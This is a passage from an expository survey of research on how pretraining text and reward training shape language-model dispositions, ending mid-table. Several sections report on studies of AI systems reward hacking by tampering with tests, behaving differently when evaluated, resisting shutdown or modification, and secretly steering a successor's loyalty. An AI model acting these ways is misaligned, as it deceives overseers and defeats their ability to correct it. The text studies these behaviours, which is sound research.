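Nobody outside Qwen's developer knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained, so it is hard to tell what reward training drew out of it. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch. Their corpus combined mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded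 the models for correct answers to grade-school problems and tracked which style they used.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three styles came to write almost only TinyGSM programs within one pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during that period. The share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still wrote some prose answers, its 64-attempt score stayed stable, and its final accuracy was about the same.

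Reward training sometimes made an initially less common style dominant. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but reward training shifted it to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the resulting model started with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM was still more accurate. But reward training shifted this model to OpenMathInstruct1, and its final accuracy was lower. Ideal reweighting would have favoured the more accurate style in both cases, so the second result is another departure from the formula.

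A larger model, with one billion parameters and pretrained on the same three styles, moved to prose instead of TinyGSM programs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it was better able to get answers right in prose. The same corpus and reward can therefore produce different habits in models of different sizes, so a developer can't reliably predict the resulting habit from the corpus alone.

Training also strengthened details within a style. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially mixed two kinds of quotation mark in its programs and gradually settled on one. The choice does not affect whether a program runs. The preferred mark may have spread because it accompanied correct answers, like the courteous opening in the earlier example.

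### Two opening tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that much of the gain from reward training can come from the first two tokens of an answer. Half of the correct answers from the base version of Olmo-3-7B began with a full stop (completing the prompt's last sentence) and a blank line, compared with 14% of the incorrect ones. The researchers then tested the unchanged model by writing this opening for it and letting it continue.

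The researchers chose the opening from 20 that the model was already fairly likely to produce. For each one, they sampled 16 continuations on each of 30 problems, then picked the opening whose continuations agreed most often on the final answer. This method needs no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and blank line, which form a single token, followed by "Okay".

In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the model has to find the size of the school. When its response began with "Answer", the model immediately gave the wrong number, 1,002. When it began with "Okay", the model reasoned for about 335 tokens and got 1,251, which is correct.

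The table compares the base model, the base model with the fixed opening, and a version that the Olmo team trained with rewards, starting directly from the base model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Test | Base model | Base model with opening | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Grade-school problems | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
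| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
| Programming | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%, the same as reward training did. Random openings did little for Olmo, which scored between 27% and 47% with them, so the benefit doesn't come from simply disrupting the model's usual opening. Length doesn't fully explain it either, because with some other openings the model wrote answers about twice as long and scored lower than it did with no fixed opening.

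Over 300 steps, reward training with GRPO raised the probability of Olmo's useful opening from 14% to 65% and that of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. Wang and colleagues compared the two models' next-token probabilities after the same preceding text. The differences were largest at the first two positions and small after that.

Their most informative test swapped the openings. One version of Olmo wrote the start of each answer, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and a version then wrote the rest. The scores on MATH-500 were:

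| | Base model continues | Reward-trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model opens** | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| **Reward-trained model opens** | 77.7% | 75.1% |

The score changed by more than 30 points depending on which model wrote the opening, but by less than three depending on which wrote the rest. Unlike in the example of the fawning servants, the two effects barely interact, so it is reasonable to credit nearly all of the gain to the opening. The researchers also edited a single weight matrix so that the base model started with "Okay" on its own, and its accuracy was then close to its accuracy with the fixed opening.

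The result is weaker on harder problems. The opening recovered only about half of the gain from reward training on AIME 2024, and about four-fifths on AMC. Within 16 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 69% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 57% for the base model with the opening, although a test of 30 problems leaves wide margins of error. Reward training seems to have improved something besides the opening on these problems, but the swap test can't identify it because it covered only MATH-500.

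The method also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored no higher than 2% on MATH-500 with the same prompt and any of the openings the researchers tried. Other groups had already reported that reinforcement learning gives Llama models limited gains. This fits the view that reward training mainly draws out what is already useful in the base model, and so helps less when earlier training left less to draw out.

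### How "Okay" became a cue

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to particular training data. Olmo's midtraining data contains many synthetic reasoning traces, and about 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether this association matters, the researchers changed the data and repeated a shortened version of midtraining, with 10 billion tokens. In one version they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In another they made the same replacement and also put "Okay," in place of the "Question:" label in a collection of short quiz items. The scores on MATH-500 were:

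| Opening word after a blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | Replaced, with "Okay," before quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

Given "Chicken" and a factorisation problem, the model trained on the original data made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited data solved the problem. The second model still treated chicken as a bird or a food in most ordinary sentences. When the researchers edited the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 77%, compared with 18% without the edit.

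An instruction can work in the same way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix, asking the model to "Think duck duck goose" raised its score from 6% to 17%. The score with the usual instruction was 15%. Much of a model's apparent response to an instruction's meaning may depend on which texts the phrase appeared in.

These experiments show that predictive training determined which words set off deliberation, but not that deliberation came from human writing. The synthetic traces came from QwQ, Gemini and other models, and developers commonly use reward to train models to reason at length. Some of the reasoning that Olmo already had for its reward training to draw out may therefore come from another developer's reward training, like the mannerism that Olmo 3 might copy from R1.

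The traces can't be the whole explanation, however, because "Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model saw the midtraining mix. The advantage grew during midtraining, and the model's typical continuation changed from "Okay, so I'm not sure" to "Okay, let's see". But part of the association came from the pretraining corpus, which may also be why "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the midtraining data. People think aloud in web text, but a recent web corpus may also contain text by other models, so this finding doesn't prove that the source was human.

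### Shortcuts the pretrained model almost never found

Evidence that reward can do more than this comes from longer training and more closely controlled tasks. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that a model trained long enough with reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues' counts for a ProRL model can't show whether the reasoning is new, because the model could solve a new problem with either a new method or one that the base model used too rarely to be observed.

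Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task that let them tell these cases apart. It uses strings of letters and a fixed set of rules for replacing one string with another. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to shrink to "c" and "bc" to shrink to "a", then "bae" can shrink to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers pretrained a small network on random chains of single replacements, some expanding the string and some shrinking it. They then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right single letter.

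The reward depended only on whether the steps were in the right format, with each starting from the string the previous step had produced, and whether they ended at the right letter. It didn't depend on whether each step followed the rules, but the researchers could check this separately because they knew all the rules.

The model had 256 tokens for each attempt, and the harder problems had step-by-step solutions that exceeded this limit. The ordinary solution fits at difficulty 1, is one step too long at difficulty 2, and so on up to difficulty 5. To solve a problem whose ordinary solution doesn't fit, the model has to combine steps, for instance by going directly from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no combined steps.

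With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2 and one at difficulty 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at difficulties 4 and 5. Those nearly 33,000 failed attempts suggest an average success rate below about one in 11,000. After reward training, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts, even though training had included only difficulties 1 to 3.

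The model gradually learned to combine steps. For the first 5,000 or so rounds of training, it mainly became better at single steps. Valid combined steps then became more common and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Late in training, most combined steps were ones the model had used before. The easier problems probably made this learning possible, because a difficulty 2 problem needs only one saved step, which a model can occasionally find by chance. A mix of difficulties thus works much like the partial credit in the experiments by Clay and colleagues.

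"Hard" here means "too long for the token limit". The pretrained model could be capable of every step of a solution and still run out of tokens, and it might have solved more problems with a higher limit. Reward training added a shorter method built from familiar steps. This was a real addition, since the base model almost never produced such solutions, but it differs from learning a rule that was new to the model.

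### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested whether the model needed reward to learn this or could have learned it by imitating its own successes. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model attempts the same kinds of problem, the program discards the failures, and the model learns to predict the successful attempts token by token. Both methods train on the model's own text, so this is a fairly clean comparison of the two objectives.

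Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and its gap with reward training was largest on the hardest problems. The imitating model also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. An attempt can contain an invalid step and happen to end at the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then trains the model to copy the whole attempt, including the invalid step.

GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose the model makes *G* attempts and *n* succeed. A certain step appears in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, training makes the step more common when

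*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*)

is positive, and less common when it is negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. GRPO discourages the step, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat it.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, imitating good answers and reward training with comparisons would push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because the model learns in repeated rounds from a few attempts at a time. This gives reward training an advantage that should apply to manners of speech as well as to mathematical steps. Imitation copies any mannerism in the good answers, but reward training can remove one that is more common in bad answers.

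Pretraining still determined whether shortcuts developed. When the pretraining data rarely had several shrinking steps in a row, reward training never reliably produced shortcuts. The researchers also made a corpus with about as many shrinking steps as one that had worked, but with fewer of them in sequence, and the model trained on it also did poorly. Training on individual steps was not enough without examples of a reduction carried through.

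To test a larger model, the researchers had Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary symbols to keep the model from relying on what it already knew about them. They used SFT to teach it to remove one operation at a time, then GRPO to reward correct answers within 128 tokens. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid combined step.

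The model's new skill was broader than a list of memorised answers but didn't extend to logical simplification in general. Training required the model to remove parts of a circuit that always have the same value. In 7 of 9 cases, it correctly applied this idea to a pattern that training had never required it to simplify. It never used a different kind of simplification, reducing "(X and Y) or X" to "X", although 11 test circuits allowed it.

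### When reward selects and when it improves

The token-cue and rewriting experiments differ in what the models had already learned before reward training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, varied this deliberately. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. In some problems the model applied a list of operations to a starting number. In others it saw the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second, but either method can solve both.

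One group of models learned only the forward method during SFT, another only the backward method, and a third saw both, assigned to problems at random. All the SFT problems had two to five steps. The researchers then applied GRPO either to problems of the same length or to longer ones, and tested every model on problems of six to nine steps:

| Methods in the SFT data | After SFT | After reward on 2–5 steps | After reward on 6–9 steps |
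|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The models that knew both methods learned which one to use for which problem, mostly within about 40 training steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *strategy selection*. It accounted for most of the gain and could happen only if SFT had supplied both methods. Forward-only models stayed at about 11% on problems that called for working backwards, however they were trained.

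*Strategy improvement*, which makes a known method more reliable, was slower and needed harder problems. Backward-only models went from 39% to 96% on long problems that suited their method when the reward stage included long problems, but got worse when it included only short ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then joined several problems into a chain, with each answer feeding into the next. Reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five if the SFT data included chains of two, but brought no improvement if the data included only separate problems, even though the model could do each part. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a 2025 report by Yuan and colleagues that models can learn to combine separate skills through reward training. They saw no entirely new strategy emerge in their experiments, but point to ProRL as a sign that longer training on hard problems might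 produce one.

The rewriting experiment suggests some reasons for the difference. Its token limit made shortcuts necessary, its easier problems rewarded the first small shortcuts, and its training ran for well over 10,000 rounds, compared with 500 to 1,000 steps for Krishnamurthy and colleagues. But the rewriting model still needed chains of steps in its pretraining data, much as theirs needed some chained problems. Reward training therefore seems to select an existing method when the starting model already has a good one, and to build a new method when the model has the parts, has seen them used together, and can earn reward for partial progress. Building takes longer, and there is less evidence of it from large models.

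### From solving problems to dispositions

Reward training improved Olmo's results on MATH-500 mostly by making the model more likely to work through a problem before answering, not by giving it the capability to solve a new class of problem. The base model used phrases such as "let me check" in half of its answers, compared with 94% for the reward-trained model and 98% for the base model with the fixed opening. The base model already had the capability, but a user who asked it only one question would often not have seen it.

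Pass@k is therefore the wrong measure for dispositions. Over 1,000 conversations, it would hardly distinguish a model that insults one user in a hundred from one that insults every second user. Reward changed the frequency of behavior in these experiments, so even if Yue and colleagues are right that it adds no new reasoning, it could still be the main reason that one model flatters or refuses more often than another.

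The tendency Olmo acquired was also less stable than its score suggests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75% on MATH-500 with the prompt wording used in its reward training, but 53% with a different instruction for the same problems. Adding the fixed opening brought it back to 78%. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 90% to 54% and recovered to 92%. Reward training had taught these models to begin well after one prompt wording, so they had only partly acquired a disposition.

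How a response begins also affects refusals. Wang and colleagues found that an apologetic start made the base version of Olmo-3-7B refuse both harmless and harmful requests. The start that had helped with mathematics made it refuse more selectively, closer to the post-trained versions. Small differences in wording and spacing had large effects. A base model can therefore respond to the same request in several ways, and reward training could change its apparent character a great deal by changing how its responses begin.

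A model can use a method more often after reward training without having gained a general preference for it. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the reward-stage problems suitable for working forwards, their model worked forwards about 90% of the time because it chose the method that fitted each problem. A different mix of problems would have produced a different percentage. Similarly, a model could appear to have become blunter in general if the reward stage contained many requests for criticism.

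## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test whether a disposition depends on the pretraining text by training models that differ only in that text, giving them identical post-training and comparing their behaviour. This is the most direct test available, because it shows how a model would have behaved with a different corpus. Wang and colleagues used this method to study problem-solving, replacing "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's midtraining data. Others have used it to study dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down.

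Few groups can afford to pretrain models on altered text. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, which is low by commercial standards, but they could train only one model per corpus. Small differences between their models may therefore be due to chance.

### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues wanted to test *self-fulfilling misalignment*, the idea that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly will behave badly when it acts as an AI. They take the term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Anthropic has explained some of its models' misbehaviour this way. According to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

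The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained the baseline model on the unfiltered corpus. For a second model, they used a list of banned terms to filter out text about AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining corpus. The list covered AI companies, ordinary technical vocabulary and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter also removed harmless text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics, so the experiment can't show which part of the removed text mattered.

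Two more models were trained on the full corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write the test questions, 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, language models then wrote thousands of news articles, lecture transcripts, stories and other texts about an AI in a similar situation, including its reasons for choosing one option.

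The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the synthetic text. The researchers also trained versions that saw synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Its last column is for the questions with matching documents, asked after post-training with an instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

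| Pretraining text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
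| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Among the base models, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The improvement carried over to questions without matching documents, so the models had not simply memorised the right choice for each scenario. However, Claude wrote these questions in the same format as the ones with matching documents, so the two sets were fairly similar.

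A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the baseline model, at 45%, and the model given bad examples throughout, at 51%, may have had little preference either way. But the models given bad examples late clearly favoured misaligned actions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that concentrated text about AI can make a model more or less misaligned, but weaker evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned.

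One post-training result supports the idea that ordinary web text has some effect. Telling the baseline model that it was an AI assistant, without mentioning honesty or harmlessness, raised its misaligned choices from 35% to 41%. The same instruction made almost no difference to the model trained without text about AI, which stayed at about 31%. One would expect this if the word "AI" made the baseline model draw on the text about AI systems in its pretraining data.

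In a separate comparison, the researchers added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than the documents based on the scenarios. They suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that a small model may not generalise from kindness on a river journey to a decision about its own shutdown. Even the more effective documents hardly changed the base models' scores on a standard test of broad personality traits, so these documents seem to have taught a fairly specific way of behaving.

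### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. This post-training reduced the largest gap between any two models from 73 percentage points to 33. After post-training, the model given good examples throughout made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

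The result for the model given bad examples throughout is harder to explain. Its rate of misaligned choices fell during post-training from 51% to 21%, well below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. But the models given bad examples only late ended above the baseline, at 42% and 43%. They were trained on about a tenth as many of these documents, so perhaps the amount or the timing matters. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the misaligned choices of the model given bad examples throughout had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when its training text still contained bad examples at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that drop. A developer therefore can't assume that bad text in the corpus will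 produce a worse assistant.

Tice and colleagues gave the same test to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, whose developers had not used their documents. Under the same instruction, it made misaligned choices only 8% of the time. Olmo 2 differs from their models in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can get a similar score without the special pretraining documents.

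The safety examples in this experiment's post-training mostly taught the model to refuse requests for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the test covers deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Safety examples aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the gap further. The researchers also used no reinforcement learning after DPO.

A further experiment tested whether more fine-tuning would undo the effect. Earlier work had suggested that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour with further training. After another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python exercises, the models mostly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training.

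The test remains a serious limitation, because choosing the aligned option in a two-option question is much easier than behaving well over a long task with many possible actions. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to be tested realistically on such tasks, so the results don't show how they would act as agents.

### A character written into the corpus

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that added text in the assistant's own voice to the corpus from the start of pretraining. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of values that the assistant should follow. A Qwen model then wrote first-person comments on about 10% of the documents, reacting to each text in light of those values. The researchers inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after a marker that stood for the assistant. The comments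 averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model's training text had no comments, another's had them throughout pretraining, and a third's had the same comments only during midtraining. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers that Qwen had written in the same voice and under the same constitution.

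At the end of pretraining, the comments seemed to have had very little effect. On four-option questions about the constitution, the model trained with comments throughout scored 52.1% and the model without them 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After fine-tuning, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The gap grew more on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model with comments chose the risky option less often than the model without them, by 2.8 percentage points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after.

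Minder and colleagues call the process behind this change *persona binding*. Pretraining teaches the network a character with certain values, and fine-tuning ties that character to the assistant. To test this, they kept the fine-tuning prompts but replaced the answers in the character's voice with the original answers from public datasets. The comments then gave no clear advantage on the dilemmas. Using the same assistant marker in pretraining and fine-tuning mattered much less than using the same voice.

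This may also explain why Tice and colleagues found large differences before post-training, while Minder and colleagues found almost none. Tice and colleagues trained on documents about how AI systems behave, and their test told the base model that it was an AI. In Minder and colleagues' study, the comments came from one speaker among many, and the plain-text questions probably gave the base model little reason to answer as that speaker. The question format also changed after post-training, which could account for some of the apparent growth in the gap.

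This result is a real case of the interaction described in the fawning servants example. The comments had little effect on responses to the dilemmas without matching fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning had less effect on a model that had never seen the comments. Crediting the whole 18-point gap to pretraining would be correct for this pair of models, but misleading because the gap also depended on the fine-tuning.

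The researchers also tested for values that could have come only from pretraining. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that called for it. The model that had seen the comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without comments never did. The first model had therefore learned something from pretraining that its fine-tuning never mentioned. However, the test measured whether the models cited a principle, not whether they followed it, and the second model could not have cited an article that appeared nowhere in its training.

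Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60%, which had little effect on the results of the value tests. But those examples mainly target harmful requests, and the researchers did not try longer fine-tuning aimed at the values themselves, or any reward training. Their evidence is therefore too limited to support their conclusion that post-training can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining.

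### When the text has to appear

The two experiments disagree about timing. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples in the last billion tokens gave nearly the same final result as adding them throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, comments that appeared only in midtraining didn't improve choices on the dilemmas, and the model trained on them throughout did 19 points better. Both models were trained on the same comments and documents, so the difference came from when the comments appeared.

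One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents described the kind of choice their test asked about. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI should respond to a shutdown order, but not enough for it to learn general values from comments on ordinary web pages. The benefit of including comments throughout pretraining also increased with scale. They improved the dilemma score by only 2.2 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, compared with 18.2 points in the larger experiment. With just two sizes and one run of each model, it is hard to know whether this growth would continue.

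Adding comments only in midtraining improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as including them throughout. This resistance was easier to remove. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The same training lowered every model's performance on the value tests, but the models that had seen comments from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented both effects.

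Early comments didn't improve every kind of behaviour. In dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human attempts to modify it, the model without comments made the fewest risky choices. A constitution can apparently make a model more truthful and protective in general without making it more willing to accept correction.

### Learning behaviour from statements alone

Neither experiment required pretraining text in which a user's question is followed by a good answer. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Taken out of context* that statements about a chatbot could change how a model behaves, even without an example of the behaviour. They fine-tuned a base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training data included no German answers from it. The researchers then asked the model a question in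 English as if it were Pangolin, without mentioning German.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description. Its average success rate across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they instead used 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the rate rose to 17%. Larger models did better. Web text also repeats popular ideas in many wordings, so popular ideas about AI may affect a model more than a single widely copied sentence would.

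Even small models could learn to repeat the descriptions accurately, but they were much worse at acting on them. Asking a model what an assistant should do is therefore a poor test of how the model itself will behave. Acting on the descriptions was even harder when the model had to combine facts from different documents, such as that a company called Latent made Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best average score in that test was 9%.

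These experiments fine-tuned models on small, artificial datasets. GPT-3 could already write German, so the descriptions changed its tendencies rather than giving it a new skill.

Statements can also teach a model a habit that depends on the situation. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when the prompt said it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this. Marks and colleagues explain both results by character selection, meaning that a description of the assistant is evidence about which character the network should simulate. Published descriptions of how models behave in safety tests could therefore, in principle, influence how later models behave in those tests.

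Type hints and German are harmless, but *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report by Hu, Wright and colleagues from January 2025, studies a behaviour that developers want to avoid. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. One set of synthetic documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another said that Claude never does it. Neither set included demonstrations of reward hacking, and both used words related to it about equally often.

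The documents had modest effects in both directions. In a base version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. In the largest model, the second set also reduced reward hacking, but it increased the share of answers with written reasoning about how to maximise reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of the documents described following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward, and the model seems to have learned to focus on reward as well as to follow the advice.

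### What reward training does to these effects

None of these pretraining experiments used reward training on the scale of leading laboratories, which is the main gap in this evidence. Tice and colleagues stopped after DPO, and Minder and colleagues stopped after SFT. Minder and colleagues point out that some laboratories already use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they leave open whether persona binding would survive reinforcement learning on that scale.

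Hu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after training on their documents, though on a smaller scale. When they rewarded only the format of answers, the effects remained. The model trained on documents about Claude's reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without such documents. More realistic training, which rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, eliminated the increase in test tampering and nearly all of the increase in deception. Smaller differences in flattery and milder reward hacking often remained.

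These remaining differences tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training uses answers from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own. This fits the reweighting formula, in which reward changes the starting model's preferences only if they affect the score.

Anthropic reported more encouraging results in later work on Claude. It found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about admirable AIs, improved alignment, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. According to a summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), the company used Haiku-class models and training tasks aimed at harmlessness. If so, the reward encouraged the same behavior as the documents. It would be harder for the improvement to survive training that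 rewards only finished work, such as code that passes its tests.

Reward can also make a document's effect much larger. In another of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the models rarely reasoned about reward after supervised training. The researchers then trained them on a task that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained earlier on documents about Claude's reward hacking also reasoned about reward much more often. The documents had affected how the models responded to later training, even though their direct effect had seemed to disappear.

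Berglund and colleagues produced the clearest example of this. They fine-tuned two sets of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on descriptions of chatbots, but left one chatbot, Pangolin, out of one set's data. They then prompted all the models to act as Pangolin, asked for a film review in English, and gave up to 1 point of reward for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German. The models that weren't trained on descriptions of Pangolin learned to write positive reviews but never discovered the larger reward. After 500 training steps, the models that were trained on them answered in German 88% of the time and received almost ten times as much reward as the others.

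All the models received the same reward, but only those trained on the Pangolin documents produced enough German for it to reinforce. After the reward training, those models also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. A few sentences about one character had determined which behaviour was reinforced, and the reinforcement then made that behaviour much more general.

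## Values and personality measured at each training stage

Researchers can ask an existing model the same questions after each stage of its training and see when its answers change. This takes less compute than pretraining on altered text, but it requires the model's intermediate versions. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, releases Olmo's, so outside researchers can also change one component and compare the result with the official version.

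A jump during SFT shows that SFT changed this model, but not what the same SFT would have done to a model pretrained on a different corpus.

### Questioning a base model

Measurements taken before post-training are the hardest to interpret, because base models don't reliably answer questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three base models. The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of what it said. If their answers had been taken at face value, the models would have seemed to hold strong opinions that depended on the order of the options, so Liu and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

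Free-text questions work better, but researchers still have to cue the model to answer. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues added "Response:" after each question when they tested base models. A low score before SFT can mean that the model lacks a disposition or that the question failed to bring it out. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, for example, the pretraining comments had little visible effect until after fine-tuning.

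### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's values by the positions it took. They asked it 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92%.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and that rate was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. After training on Alpaca, the same base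 model gave supportive answers 15 points more often, while its rate of neutral answers stayed about the same.

The difference comes from the training data. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on related topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. A developer who used WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions would therefore also teach it GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides.

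Some of the early change may be the model learning to answer questions at all, but that wouldn't explain why the same base model moved in different directions on the two datasets.

### When preference training changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference pairs, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the frozen copy of the model. The table shows the change in supportive answers, in percentage points, after training on one of these sets.

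| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 | +11 | +20 |
| DPO | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| SimPO | +11 | +18 | +27 |

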